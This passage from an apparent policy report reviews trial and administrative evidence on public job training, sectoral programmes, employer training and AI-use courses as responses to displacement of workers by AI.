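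Adult women who were offered training earned $300 to $600 a year more than the control group in each of the first four years. In the fifth year they earned about $6,600, compared with $6,200 for the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Men gained $300 to $500 a year, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first three years. Employment also rose, by two or three percentage points among women in most years, but this effect faded too. The offer of training had no significant effect on earnings or employment in any year for people under 22.

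GAO concluded that the programme had no significant effect after five years. The Labor Department objected, reasonably, that this put too much weight on a single year. Over five years, the women's gains add up to roughly $1,600 to $2,800 per woman offered a place, which is close to the cost of the training. The estimates are also imprecise. By the fifth year, young men who were offered training earned about $800 more than the control group, twice the gap for adult women, but the difference was still not statistically significant.

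The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 replaced this programme. Its successor, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA), still funds most public job training in the United States and offers much the same services. Mathematica Policy Research's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports a trial of the 1998 programme's services for poor adults and for dislocated workers, who are mostly people laid off from jobs they are unlikely to get back. It took place in 28 areas, nearly all of them chosen at random, and enrolled more than 35,000 people, most of them in 2012, when unemployment was about 8%. A lottery divided them into three groups:

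- The first could use everything, including paid training.
- The second could get one-to-one help from staff, such as career counselling, but no training from the programme for 15 months.
- The third could use only basic services, such as job listings, for the same 15 months.

People in all three groups could still train elsewhere if they paid for it themselves or found other funding, and many did. Over 30 months, 50% of the first group enrolled in some training, compared with 41% of the second and 34% of the third.

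The offer of training did not raise earnings or employment over 30 months of surveys and 36 months of official records. Mathematica calls this result inconclusive. The offer increased the share of people who trained by only nine percentage points. By the formula above, if each extra trainee had gained $2,000 a year, average earnings in the two groups would have differed by just $180, probably too little to detect.

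One-to-one help did better. In the official records, people who could get it earned about $3,300 (7%) more over three years than those with only basic services. In the surveys, they earned $7,100 (20%) more over 30 months. The survey figure is hard to believe, because they received on average only 27 more minutes of one-to-one help than the basic-services group, along with more workshops, skills assessments and help with expenses. The official records cover everybody in the trial and don't depend on memory, so $3,300 is the better estimate. Even at that level, Mathematica calculates that society gained about $3,000 per person from the help.

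In the surveys, people who could get both training and one-to-one help earned $3,400 more than the group with basic services, but $3,700 less than people who could get the help alone. Most of that $3,700 gap must be due to chance. If training had caused the whole gap, with nine extra trainees in every hundred people, each extra trainee would have lost about $41,000, which is more than the average person in the basic group earned in the whole 30 months.

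The training may still have been poorly chosen. Only 41% of people in the first group who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it, and about one trainee in five dropped out.

### Training for a single industry

Sectoral programmes try to avoid this mismatch by starting from employers' needs. They choose an industry that is hiring and pays well, screen applicants, teach them skills that lead to a recognised certificate, and help them find a job. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four evaluations of such programmes, with 6,465 participants in total.

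WorkAdvance tested one model at four providers, with 2,564 people who enrolled between 2011 and 2013. One provider was Per Scholas, a New York charity that trains people for information technology (IT) jobs. Project QUEST helps low-income adults in San Antonio, mostly Hispanic women, to study full-time at community colleges for jobs in health care. Year Up takes people aged 18 to 24 and gives them six months of classes followed by a six-month internship, usually in IT or finance.

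| Programme | Length of training | Effect on earnings | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, all four providers | 2 to 32 weeks | +12% in year 6 | $4,459 to $7,527 |
| Per Scholas, within WorkAdvance | 15 weeks | +31% in years 2 and 3 | $4,459 |
| Project QUEST | 1 to 3 years | +15% in year 11 | about $10,500, plus college costs |
| Year Up | 1 year | +30% in year 7 | $28,290 |

(The WorkAdvance and Per Scholas costs are net of what similar services for the control group cost.)

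In the seventh year of the Year Up trial, participants earned $8,251 more than the control group, according to Abt Global's *Evaluating Year Up's Programs for Young Adults*. The trial randomised 2,544 people, so the estimate is fairly reliable. The gains are some of the largest in any American trial of training, and they lasted, unlike those of the 1982 programme. Fein and Dastrup's *Benefits That Last* (2022) estimates that each dollar spent returned $2.46 to society over seven years, up from $1.66 over five.

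The evidence for Project QUEST is weaker. Its trial had only about 340 participants, and those in the programme earned less than the control group for the first two years because they were studying. Arnold Ventures' *Long-term (9- and 11-year) earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial* reports earnings gains of $5,726 in the ninth year and $4,616 in the eleventh, but the eleventh-year gain is significant only at the looser 10% level.

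WorkAdvance's effects differed widely between providers. In the second and third years, Per Scholas raised earnings by $4,877 a year. The providers in Ohio and Tulsa raised them by $1,532 and $870, though both gains could be due to chance. The fourth, St. Nick's Alliance in New York, had no effect, though it cost the most. Per Scholas enrolled about a quarter of the participants and produced about two thirds of the total gain. MDRC's *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* also concludes that sectoral programmes can raise earnings in the long term, but not all do.

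### Why some sectoral programmes work

The successful programmes got people better jobs as well as more work. In WorkAdvance, earnings rose by 13% in the second and third years, but the number of quarters in which people had any earnings rose by only 5%. The share working in the industry they had trained for rose from 21% to 45%. Participants' occupations paid an average of $4,789 a year more than the control group's.

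The choice of industry therefore matters a great deal. St. Nick's Alliance trained people for pest control and hazardous materials clean-up. The training moved more of them into these jobs, but the jobs paid little more than those they would have found anyway.

Katz and colleagues suggest that sectoral programmes also teach the general skills that firms hesitate to pay for, and certify those skills so that trainees can use them at many employers. In the WorkAdvance trial, Per Scholas raised the share of people with a relevant certificate from 8% to 54%. Links with employers probably help too, since a provider that a firm trusts can vouch for applicants the firm would otherwise ignore.

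It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the course and how much from help finding a job. At first, the Ohio and Tulsa providers tried to place about half of their participants in jobs before training them. Staff thought this worked badly and largely gave it up, and later participants seem to have gained more. But nobody randomised the order, and the difference between earlier and later participants could be due to chance.

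If the gains came only from a temporary shortage of, say, IT technicians, they should have shrunk as other people learned the same skills. They persisted, which suggests that the programmes helped people into better careers. Later trials are less encouraging, and show that the sectoral model doesn't guarantee good results. A manufacturing programme in Illinois raised earnings by 28% in its second year, but three health care programmes had no detectable effect after three years. People in those three programmes received hardly any more training than the control group, and the programmes seem to have aimed at worse-paid jobs than Project QUEST did.

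### What screening means for the most vulnerable

Screening limits whom the results of these trials apply to, though the comparison remains fair because the lottery takes place among people who have already passed. WorkAdvance providers required reading and maths at a sixth- to tenth-grade level, roughly what schools expect of children aged 11 to 16, and Per Scholas required a high school diploma or its equivalent. Some applicants had to pass a drug test. Applicants also had to attend interviews and information sessions, which probably put off people who were less motivated or had no childcare.

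The programmes therefore served poor people who were ready for a demanding course. If a government dropped the screening to reach more people, it might not get the same gains, and employers might stop trusting the provider's recommendations. Katz and colleagues mention a proposal to use youth programmes or subsidised jobs to prepare people who fail the tests, but none of the trials they review tested it.

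Most of the clerks whom Manning and Aguirre classify as vulnerable to AI could probably pass these tests, because office work already requires reading, arithmetic and turning up on time. Age, low savings and a lack of similar jobs are more likely to hold them back. Screening would exclude fewer of them than of the long-term unemployed, but a 58-year-old secretary with no savings may be unable to study full-time for a year even if she gets in.

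### Evidence from other countries

The best-known international summary is a 2018 analysis by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber that pools evaluations from many countries. According to Katz and colleagues, it finds that programmes that build skills have more lasting effects on earnings than those that mainly help people search for work or place them in jobs quickly.

This seems to contradict the American trial in which one-to-one help raised earnings and training didn't. Timing may explain part of the difference. Help with a job search raises earnings as soon as someone finds work, while trainees first lose earnings because they are studying. Project QUEST would have looked like a failure after two years. But timing is unlikely to explain the poor results of the public training that Mathematica studied, because a typical trainee had finished after eight months and the records ran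 for more than two years after that.

Barnow and Smith report that, in American studies, adult women usually gain the most from training, followed by adult men and then young people. Results for young people are often disappointing. Job Corps, a mostly residential programme for disadvantaged young people, and YouthBuild, which teaches construction, each raised earnings by less than 10% after three to four years. Year Up's much larger effect is unusual, and the programme's heavy screening may be one reason for it.

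Results from trials in poorer countries are consistent with those from the sectoral trials. In Uganda, vocational training that led to a certificate raised young people's earnings for longer than firm-based training of the same length. A Colombian trial suggests that courses may need to teach both technical skills and soft skills, such as teamwork.

### Do trainees take other people's jobs?

A training programme can look effective in a trial even if it creates no jobs. Suppose 20 people apply for 10 vacancies, and a programme trains half of them. If employers then hire seven of the trainees and three of the others, the measured effect on employment will be 40 percentage points. But ten people would have been hired without the programme too, so the training only changed who got the jobs.

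To measure whether a programme helps its participants at the expense of other job-seekers, researchers have to compare untrained people in places that have the programme with similar people in places that don't. Bruno Crépon and colleagues did this in France in a trial of job-search help for young unemployed people, randomising both places and people. Much of the participants' gain came at the expense of other job-seekers where unemployment was high, but there was no sign of this where it was low.

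The French trial tested help with job searches rather than training, which may do less harm to other job seekers because it can make workers more productive. Katz and colleagues add that sectoral programmes choose industries that are short of workers, and that anyone who loses out on a well-paid job there is probably qualified for another one. That is plausible for nursing but less so for entry-level technology jobs in 2026, when young graduates already have trouble getting hired. A Per Scholas trainee who gets a help desk job may be taking it from someone with a new computer science degree and few other openings. Low unemployment is reassuring, but employers are also hiring slowly. None of the American trials measured this displacement, so their estimates of the benefit to society could be too high.

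### How far the results apply to AI

The participants in these trials differ from most people AI might displace. In the sectoral trials, over three quarters were Black or Hispanic, few had degrees, and most were out of work when they applied. The control group in WorkAdvance earned an average of only $14,636 a year in the second and third years, counting people with no earnings as zero, so a 13% gain was $1,965 a year.

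A displaced office worker has more experience, so she might find a decent job without a course and gain less from one. But she may have much more to recover. If she had earned $50,000 and gained as much from a course as the Per Scholas trainees did, she would recover about two fifths of the long-term loss that Jacobson and colleagues found. These trials can't show whether she would gain that much, and this is the largest gap in the evidence for retraining as a response to AI.

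Another problem is that some of the programmes with the largest gains prepared people for work that AI can now do. The most common jobs among Per Scholas trainees who went into IT were computer user support specialist and network administrator. User support is much like customer support, where employment of the youngest workers has fallen since ChatGPT's release. An older programme in Boston raised earnings by more than a quarter by training people for clerical jobs in medical offices. Medical secretaries are now among the most exposed workers in Manning and Aguirre's table.

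Jobs that AI can't easily do often pay much less. Among people who entered the Ohio provider's target industries, the most common job was personal care aide, where earnings averaged about $13,000 a year. Among Tulsa's trainees who entered its target industries, the most common job was truck driver, at about $30,000, compared with $49,000 for user support. Nursing, one of the jobs that Project QUEST trains people for, may be the best exception, since it pays fairly well and much of the work is physical and personal. But it takes years of study, which is hard for someone who has just lost her income.

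Good providers can change what they teach. Per Scholas taught computer repair and refurbishment in the early 2000s and a wider range of IT skills a decade later, and it raised trainees' earnings substantially both times. It might adapt successfully again, but the earlier change was from one kind of entry-level technology job to another, and AI may reduce the overall number of such jobs.

Year Up's design suits the young people missing from payroll records better than a classroom course does. During its six-month internship, they work beside experienced staff and learn some of the tacit knowledge that beginners used to pick up in their first job. But the programme depends on employers wanting beginners. According to AmeriCorps, the federal agency for volunteering and service, employers' payments for interns covered 59% of Year Up's cost, or about $16,700 of the $28,290 per person. If firms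 stop hiring juniors because AI does their work, Year Up could lose much of its funding, and its graduates could lose the jobs it prepares them for.

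## Records of retraining from routine and exposed jobs

The trials rarely enrolled office workers, but records of public training programmes include many people from office and service jobs. Among people who trained under the current programme, WIOA, the most common previous jobs were customer service representative and cashier, according to Jacobs and Canedy. These records have no randomly chosen control group, but they cover millions of people and, for some, list the jobs they held before and after training.

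### What WIOA pays for

WIOA funds job centres across the United States, where staff help people look for work. It also pays for training through three programmes, one for young people, one for dislocated workers, and one for adults that gives priority to people on low incomes. Adult trainees usually get a voucher and choose their own course. Jacobs and Canedy cite research by David Deming that counted over 75,000 courses, with no comparable figures on how well each one works.

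Most WIOA participants receive no training. The table shows the Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2024 Participants Served Among Core WIOA Programs*, which covers July 2024 to June 2025.

| Programme | People served | People trained | Share trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 250,160 | 109,506 | 44% |
| Dislocated workers | 187,108 | 37,119 | 20% |
| Young people | 125,531 | 34,956 | 28% |
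| Job-search help | 2,561,317 | not applicable | |

Trainees made up about 6% of the total, counting people in two programmes twice. The average from 2016 to 2023 was about 5%. Only one in five dislocated workers received training, although they are the group most like the people AI might displace.

The training is also cheap. The Department of Labor's *Statewide Performance Report WIOA Adult PY 2024* puts the cost at $2,469 per adult trainee, a little over half of what Per Scholas spent. Only 37% of adult trainees got jobs related to their courses.

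### Earnings after leaving an exposed job

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, used WIOA records from 2012 to 2024 to estimate how much training raises the pay of people from exposed jobs. They compared each trainee with a similar person who had received only job-search help. In the paper's first version, from August 2025, both people had to have left the programme in the same year and come from the same broad occupation group and the same fifth of AI exposure. Among those who met these conditions, they picked the person closest to the trainee in age, sex, race, education, benefits and location. The earnings return is the difference in the pair's later earnings.

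For people from highly exposed jobs, the return to retraining rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. For people from less exposed jobs, it was high throughout. Most of the gain for exposed workers came from moving to less exposed occupations, and a smaller part came from the growth of courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

The August version was more pessimistic about training for AI-intensive work. It estimated an average return of about $1,470 a quarter for people from exposed jobs, and about $1,040, or 29% less, for those who aimed at AI-intensive jobs. The current version covers another year and emphasizes the rise in returns over time instead of that gap. It still finds that people raised their pay mainly by leaving exposed work, but it attributes part of the gain to AI-related courses.

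Both versions also rank occupations by how well people who leave them retrain for better-paid work with more AI exposure. In the August version, between 25% and 40% of occupations counted as "AI retrainable". The label is a little odd, because legal workers ranked highest even though many of the paralegals among them became insurance claims clerks, whose work AI may well be able to do. Customer service representatives ranked near the bottom because they often became truck drivers or movers, which might be the safer choice.

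The $3,000 return is surprisingly large. It comes to $12,000 a year, for people who had earned about $40,000 on average. That is a gain of roughly 30%, as big as those of Per Scholas and Year Up, from a public system whose predecessor showed no gain from training in a randomised trial. There are several reasons to doubt that a clerk who loses her job in 2026 would gain as much:

- Matching can't account for motivation. In the August version, trainees were also more likely than their matches to have some work when they enrolled, which probably helped them later.
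- The August records listed occupations for only 22% of training spells, and they followed earnings for only three quarters after people left.
- Employers were unusually short of workers in 2022. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate may count for more when firms have to consider people they would normally reject. Firms are now hiring slowly.

The trainees also differ from many of the people AI may displace. Co-author Karen Ni told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most had fairly low incomes, and that they could have lost their jobs for any reason, such as a regional office closing.

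### Do participants leave routine work?

To see whether participants moved into less routine work, Jacobs and Canedy analysed 23 million completed periods of participation from 2017 to 2023. Their index gives half its weight to pay and half to routine work:

I = 0.5 × W − 0.25 × C − 0.25 × M

W is the change in pay, C is the change in routine cognitive work, and M is the change in routine manual work. All three and the index range from −1 to 1, and zero means no change.

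Suppose a factory assembler who earned $7,000 a quarter becomes a paralegal and earns $9,000. The index measures pay on a roughly logarithmic scale between the lowest and highest wages in the data. If those are $200 and $25,000 a quarter, then

W = ln(9,000 ÷ 7,000) ÷ ln(25,000 ÷ 200) = 0.05.

If her new job is also less routine, with C = −0.1 and M = −0.3, her score is 0.026 + 0.025 + 0.075, or about 0.13. All these figures are invented. She counts as a success even though her exposure to AI has risen.

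If she had instead been out of work for most of the year before the programme, averaging $500 a quarter, and then returned to the assembly line at $9,000, she would score 0.30. A worker can therefore score much higher on the index by recovering from a bad year than by changing occupation.

Even so, the median score was only 0.01. Among participants with enough data, 45% returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. Trainees did slightly better than other participants, with 61% scoring above zero compared with 58%. Over three quarters of trainees earned more than before, after inflation, but only 39% moved to less routine cognitive work and 29% to less routine manual work. Trainees had also started with much lower pay than other participants, so they had more room to improve their pay.

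Trainees seem, on average, to have moved into slightly more routine manual work, although Jacobs and Canedy describe the average shift in routine work as a small improvement. In their figures, trainees averaged 0.17 for pay, 0.02 for C and 0.06 for M. If positive values of C and M mean more routine work, the formula gives 0.065, close to the published average of 0.06. If they mean less, it gives 0.105.

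Among the larger groups, apprenticeships and courses customised for an employer did best, with 71% of people scoring above zero. Job readiness training reached 73%, but Jacobs and Canedy could calculate scores for only about 56 people. Apprentices succeeded more often than people on ordinary occupational courses, but their pay rose less and their average score was slightly lower. Employers choose their apprentices, and may pick people who would have done well anyway.

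These results come from a small sample and probably overstate how well participants did. Jacobs and Canedy could calculate the index for only about 1% of the records, because most lacked occupation codes. They also had to leave out anyone with no earnings after the programme, which excludes many of the worst outcomes.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Over 95% of the participation periods that Jacobs and Canedy studied involved no formal training. Their findings that the typical WIOA participant barely moved on the index and that a high share returned to their old industry therefore mostly describe people who only had help finding a job. These findings are consistent with Hyman and colleagues' result that training raised pay by $3,000 a quarter, because that study compared trainees with people who had only job-search help.

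The outcomes differ too. On the invented pay scale above, a rise from $7,000 to $10,000 a quarter adds only 0.04 to the index, so the median can be near zero even when some pay gains are large.

Jacobs and Canedy measured routine work, while Hyman and colleagues measured exposure to AI. A customer service representative who becomes a mover is much less exposed to AI, but her new job may involve more routine manual work.

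The studies also show different trends. The share of participants with a positive score fell from 65% in 2020 to 48% in 2023, while the return to training was rising. Nearly all those participants had no training, so trainees' advantage may have grown partly because people with only job-search help were doing worse. The fall in positive scores doesn't show that courses got worse.

### Ten years after losing a job to trade

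Both studies followed people for at most a year after they left the programme. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme dating from 1962, has a longer record. It helped workers who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring by paying for up to three years of training, typically at about $7,500 a year. It also extended their unemployment benefits while they trained, typically worth another $15,000 a year. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the programme failed to reach many of the workers who needed it.

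Workers qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance only if a government investigator agreed that trade had caused their job losses. Some investigators approved far more cases than others, and the Labor Department assigned cases largely by workload, so similar workers had different chances of approval. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used these differences to estimate the programme's effect on about 300,000 workers.

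If one investigator's usual approval rate was 10 percentage points higher than another's, a worker's chance of approval was about 6 points higher. Suppose workers with the more lenient investigator earned $3,000 more on average over the next ten years. The effect of approval itself would then be $3,000 ÷ 0.06, or $50,000.

The $3,000 is invented, but the $50,000 is Hyman's estimate. Workers gave up about $10,000 while they trained, then earned more than similar workers who weren't in the programme. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from working more. The annual gain shrank steadily and was gone after ten years, except in states where people trained for longer.

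Hyman suspects that short courses taught skills that soon became obsolete. This is plausible because the jobs people most often trained for in 2001–07 included computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator. Displaced factory workers were preparing for routine clerical work, which computers were already taking over.

The estimate covers the whole package, so it doesn't cleanly separate the effect of training from that of the extra benefits. It also applies mainly to borderline cases, where the choice of investigator mattered. An evaluation by Schochet and colleagues in 2012 was much less favourable, but it followed people for only four years, and many of them finished training in the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. After counting the costs, Hyman estimates an annual rate of return between 0% and 9.1%, and thinks this is probably too low.

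Workers from places with high unemployment gained almost twice as much from the programme as those from places with low unemployment. This seems to conflict with the high returns to WIOA training when jobs were plentiful nationally. One possible explanation is that training helps people leave a struggling town or industry, but not a weak national job market. In places with high unemployment, the programme made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

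### Danish workers who went back to college

A study of Danish workers who suffered serious injuries between 1995 and 2017 found the largest gains, from much longer training. In *Changing Tracks*, Humlum, Munch and Plato (2025) used differences in college access between trades to estimate how a degree affected these workers. A carpenter can go straight into a bachelor's programme in construction architecture, for example, but a landscape gardener first has to complete high school. Workers in the two trades had similar injuries and similar earnings before their accidents.

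Ten years after an accident, workers with direct access were about 10 percentage points more likely to have started a degree, and as a group they earned more, by about 10% of their pay before the accident. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a yearly gain of roughly 100% of former pay for each extra person who retrained. The gain is so large because these people would otherwise have ended up entirely on disability benefits. About 80% of those who retrained found work, and they earned 25% more than before the accident.

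The degrees lasted about four years, and people typically spent much of the first six years after their accidents in education. Denmark charged no tuition, and many injured students could get about $2,700 a month to live on. Each dollar of public spending on tuition and income support paid for itself four times over, according to the American Economic Association's *Rebuilding careers* (2025).

The results are encouraging about what adults can learn, but they probably overstate how much a degree would help someone displaced by AI, because a healthy clerk who loses her job can usually find other work, even if it pays less. In a 2023 draft, Humlum and colleagues calculated that if the same Danes had not been injured, retraining them would have raised their lifetime income by only about 0.7% and lost the government money.

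The injured workers also moved from physical to cognitive jobs, a move that now tends to increase exposure to AI. They succeeded by building on what they knew, as when builders studied construction engineering. A displaced office clerk who wants less exposed work may have to move into more physical work, such as nursing or a trade, where less of her experience will be useful.

### Age and the time training takes to pay off

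Suppose a course costs a worker $30,000 in lost income and then raises her pay by $5,000 a year. She breaks even after six years, so the course makes financial sense at 40 but not at 62. If the gain shrinks steadily to zero over ten years, as it did under Trade Adjustment Assistance, it adds up to only about $25,000 and she never breaks even. Public funding for tuition and living costs can make the course worthwhile for her by shifting some of the cost to taxpayers.

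WIOA records show worse results for older participants. The share with a positive score on Jacobs and Canedy's index falls from 65% at ages 20 to 24 to 59% in the late thirties and 47% in the early sixties. The index may account for some of this decline, because young people start with low pay and have more room to gain. Older participants are also more likely to be out of work when they enrol.

In Denmark, about 30% of injured workers in their twenties and thirties went back to college, compared with 7% of those in their forties and almost nobody over 50. Workers near retirement were probably right not to go back, but many in their forties would have been better off enrolling. Humlum and colleagues estimate that public support for retraining would pay for itself for about a third of workers aged 40 to 50. A worker of that age who narrowly decided against enrolling gave up about $75,000 in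 lifetime income.

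## Upskilling employees and training managers

Most people whose jobs are exposed to AI still have those jobs. Training at work costs them less than going back to college, because they keep earning while they learn. It could also share AI's gains directly, since the employers who profit from AI would pay for the courses. But employers have reasons to train workers less than would be good for everyone, and a course that raises a worker's output doesn't necessarily raise her pay.

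### Why firms may train too little

In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker separated skills useful to only one firm from general skills, which are useful to many. In a competitive market, a firm can safely pay to teach a clerk its own filing system, but if it teaches her to use a spreadsheet, rivals will bid up her pay or hire her away. Becker concluded that workers would pay for general skills themselves, often by accepting low wages while they learn.

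Yet many firms pay for general training. In papers from the late 1990s, Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained this by dropping the assumption that the labor market is competitive. Changing jobs takes time, and other employers can't easily see what a worker has learned, so her own employer can pay her less than her work is worth. If that gap grows as she becomes more skilled, the firm profits from training her.

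Suppose a course in using AI costs $4,000 and raises a clerk's output by $6,000 in total. The firm will pay for it if

(1 − q) × (rise in output − rise in pay) > cost of the course,

where q is the chance that she leaves straight afterwards. If her pay rises as much as her output, the left side is zero and the firm won't pay. If her pay rises by only $1,000 and she is sure to stay, the firm gets $5,000 back and pays. If there is a 25% chance that she leaves, it can expect only $3,750 and doesn't pay. The course would still have been worth $2,000 more than it cost, whoever employed her.

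Employers' courses are a difficult way to share AI's gains, because a firm pays for a course only if it can keep most of the return. In a trial in Indian garment factories by Achyuta Adhvaryu, Namrata Kala and Anant Nyshadham, a lottery gave some women places on a course in communication and other soft skills. Their productivity rose by more than 10%, but their pay rose by only about 0.5%.

Employers can also use contracts to stop trained workers leaving. Non-compete clauses, which forbid people to join or start a rival firm, bind a third of workers in the countries the OECD (2026) analysed. Clauses that make workers repay the cost of their training are also common. Both kinds of clause lower q, so they should encourage training, but the OECD finds that non-competes can also depress wages. Workers can't use a new skill to bargain for higher pay if they can't take it to a rival.

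Longer-lasting jobs are a better way to lower q. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website, studied a Spanish law that sharply restricted temporary contracts in 2022. Before the law, 3% of job advertisements offered training in the occupations that relied most on temporary staff, compared with 8% in those that relied on them least. By 2024 the gap had closed. Training offers didn't rise similarly in France, Germany, the Netherlands or Britain, so the law probably caused much of the increase.

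### Who gets training at work

Employers and public programmes mostly train people who are already highly skilled. The table shows the share of each group that had done any job-related learning in the year before the survey. The figures are averages across rich countries from the OECD's *Who is missing out?*, which is based on a 2023 survey of people aged 25 to 65.

| More training | Share | Less training | Share |
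|---|---|---|---|
| Highest literacy | 61% | Lowest literacy | 23% |
| Best-paid quarter | 58% | Worst-paid quarter | 34% |
| Aged 25–34 | 51% | Aged 55–65 | 26% |
| Full-time | 48% | Part-time | 40% |
| Employed | 43% | Unemployed | 36% |

Graduates are 35 percentage points more likely to train than people who didn't finish upper secondary school, a gap nearly as wide as the one by literacy. Occupation matters even among people of similar age, education and pay. In 11 countries, office clerks and customer service staff train about as rarely as cleaners and kitchen assistants, or at least at a rate closer to theirs than to skilled workers'. Clerks are also the largest group that Manning and Aguirre consider vulnerable to AI, so if training is left to employers, many of the people who need it most will probably miss out.

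The evidence on how access to training varies by type of contract is older. In 2019 the OECD reported that temporary, part-time and self-employed workers had more difficulty getting training than other workers.

Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz, writing for the OECD, report that training courses typically last less than a week, or even less than a day, and that the most common subject is health and safety. People who had taken a short, uncertified course earned 6.2% more than similar people who hadn't. But the difference was about as large for one-day courses as for those that took over a week. If the teaching itself raised pay, longer courses ought to raise it more, so employers are probably training people who would have earned more anyway.

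Employers are more willing to train people when the tools change. According to the OECD's *Why is participation not more common?*, 66% of workers whose workplace had a big change in information technology said their employer had paid for training to help them adapt. In the United States the figure was 75%.

### Courses in using AI

*Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026) separates the effect of AI training from the effect of having access to the tool. In the study, 164 law students had to spot the legal issues in an exam question. Some had no AI, some could use a language model if they wished, and some could use it after about ten minutes of training. The training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%, and raised grades by 0.27 points, about a third of a letter grade. Students who had the model but no training did no better than those with no AI, and wrote shorter answers.

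A gain of 0.27 grade points is large for a ten-minute course. Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that the course worked mainly by getting more students to use the model. If that were its only effect, the extra 15% of students who used the model would have had to gain 0.27 ÷ 0.15, or 1.8 grade points each, which is nearly two full letter grades. More likely, the course also helped students who would have used the model anyway, or chance made the effect look larger than it is.

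The largest trial took place in Pakistan's courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups:

- 1,197 received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that can search Pakistani laws and judgments, and a course on using it.
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 received only the general course.

The course on JudgeGPT consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with assignments. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the chatbot's citations. They went on to send about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for judges who had the same chatbot but only the general course. They also used it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to catch.

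Court output also rose, but for this result Mehmood and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the course from that of the chatbot. Their records cover districts rather than individual judges, so they compared districts by the share of judges who had received both. In a district with the median share, about 20%, judges resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3%, and the rate of appeals didn't rise.

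If the other judges in those districts worked at their usual pace, each trained judge must have resolved about 32% more cases (6.3 ÷ 0.20). Yet the trained judges sent only about five prompts a week, while the average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month. It seems unlikely that so little use could save so much time. Judges got the chatbot and the course by lottery, but the districts where many judges had both may have differed in other ways. The effect on use is therefore much better established than the effect on output.

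Courses can also make performance worse. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, ran a training day for 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In the afternoon session, pairs had to discuss a plan by video call and then get Copilot to draft it from the transcript. They finished far fewer documents than pairs in the morning session, who could work as they liked, and the documents they finished were worse. Many couldn't connect to their partners. Of the 165 people the researchers could classify, only 37 followed the method as intended.

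The morning group learned about Copilot's features, while the afternoon group learned to treat it as a "thought partner". The afternoon group's best documents were better than the morning group's, but either the course or the time of day could explain the difference. All five researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

A good course probably teaches people to judge AI's answers as well as to ask for them. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people studied a technical subject with or without a language model. Their grades and prior knowledge didn't predict who improved, but their skill at prompting the model and checking its output did. Anand and Idan recommend a short course in that skill, though the experiment doesn't prove that such a course can teach it.

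None of these trials measured pay. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours even where employers provided both chatbots and training. In *Moving Laggards*, Alfaro (2026) preregistered a much larger trial of training and reminder emails, planned for about 10,000 employees of a European bank. Its main outcomes are whether staff use AI, how well, and for how long, so it may not show the effect on pay either.

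The results may also soon be out of date. Only a quarter of the Pakistani judges were familiar with language models beforehand, so they had a lot to learn from a basic course. Office workers who have used chatbots for years would probably gain less from one. They may instead need to learn how to supervise AI agents, which none of these courses taught.

### Training accounts

If employers won't train clerks, a government can give clerks money for training. Since 2016, Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme has given every citizen aged 25 or over S$500 to spend on approved courses, and in 2024 it added S$4,000 for those aged 40 or over. In France, an employee's training account receives €500 a year, up to a total of €5,000. People with few qualifications receive €800 a year, up to €8,000. Workers keep the money when they change jobs, which avoids Becker's problem that employers have little reason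 to pay for skills workers can take elsewhere.

Low-skilled adults' share of training has grown in both countries. In Singapore, the gap in participation between people with high and low literacy shrank by at least 30 percentage points between 2015, just before the credit began, and 2023. In France, the gap between the least educated adults and everyone else shrank by more than 10 points between 2012 and 2023. These figures cover all job-related learning, so they don't measure use of the accounts. The OECD also warns that gaps in most countries narrowed because well-educated people trained less, and that the mix of people at each skill level may have changed.

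Some groups still miss out. Singapore has one of the widest gaps between younger and older adults, at 35 points or more, and its part-time workers train much less than its full-time workers.

Trials of simpler schemes, such as training vouchers, have had discouraging results for pay. In 2006, Swiss researchers gave training vouchers to people chosen at random. Guido Schwerdt and colleagues (2012) found no average effect on earnings or employment a year later. People with little education seemed to benefit most from the courses but were the least likely to use the vouchers. In the Netherlands, Diana Hidalgo, Hessel Oosterbeek and Dinand Webbink (2014) studied a €1,000 voucher for low-skilled workers. It raised the share who trained by almost 20 percentage points over two years but had no effect on wages. More than half of the money went to training that people would have done anyway.

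The OECD finds that about half of adults neither train nor want to. Among those who face obstacles to training, 48% mention a lack of time because of work or family, and only 13% mention cost. An account that pays the fees but not wages during the course therefore doesn't solve the most common problem. Such accounts also attract fraud. In 2017, a criminal syndicate used fake companies to claim nearly S$40 million from SkillsFuture.

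Paying employers to train people on the job would address workers' lack of time, since they would learn during paid hours. Apprenticeships had some of the best results in the American records that Jacobs and Canedy studied. But they made up only 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24, and paid on-the-job training made up less than 10%.

### Do better managers make firms more productive?

Advocates of managerial training say it might make firms more productive, lead managers to redesign jobs around AI instead of cutting them, or give ordinary workers a way into better-paid supervisory jobs. The evidence is strongest for the productivity claim.

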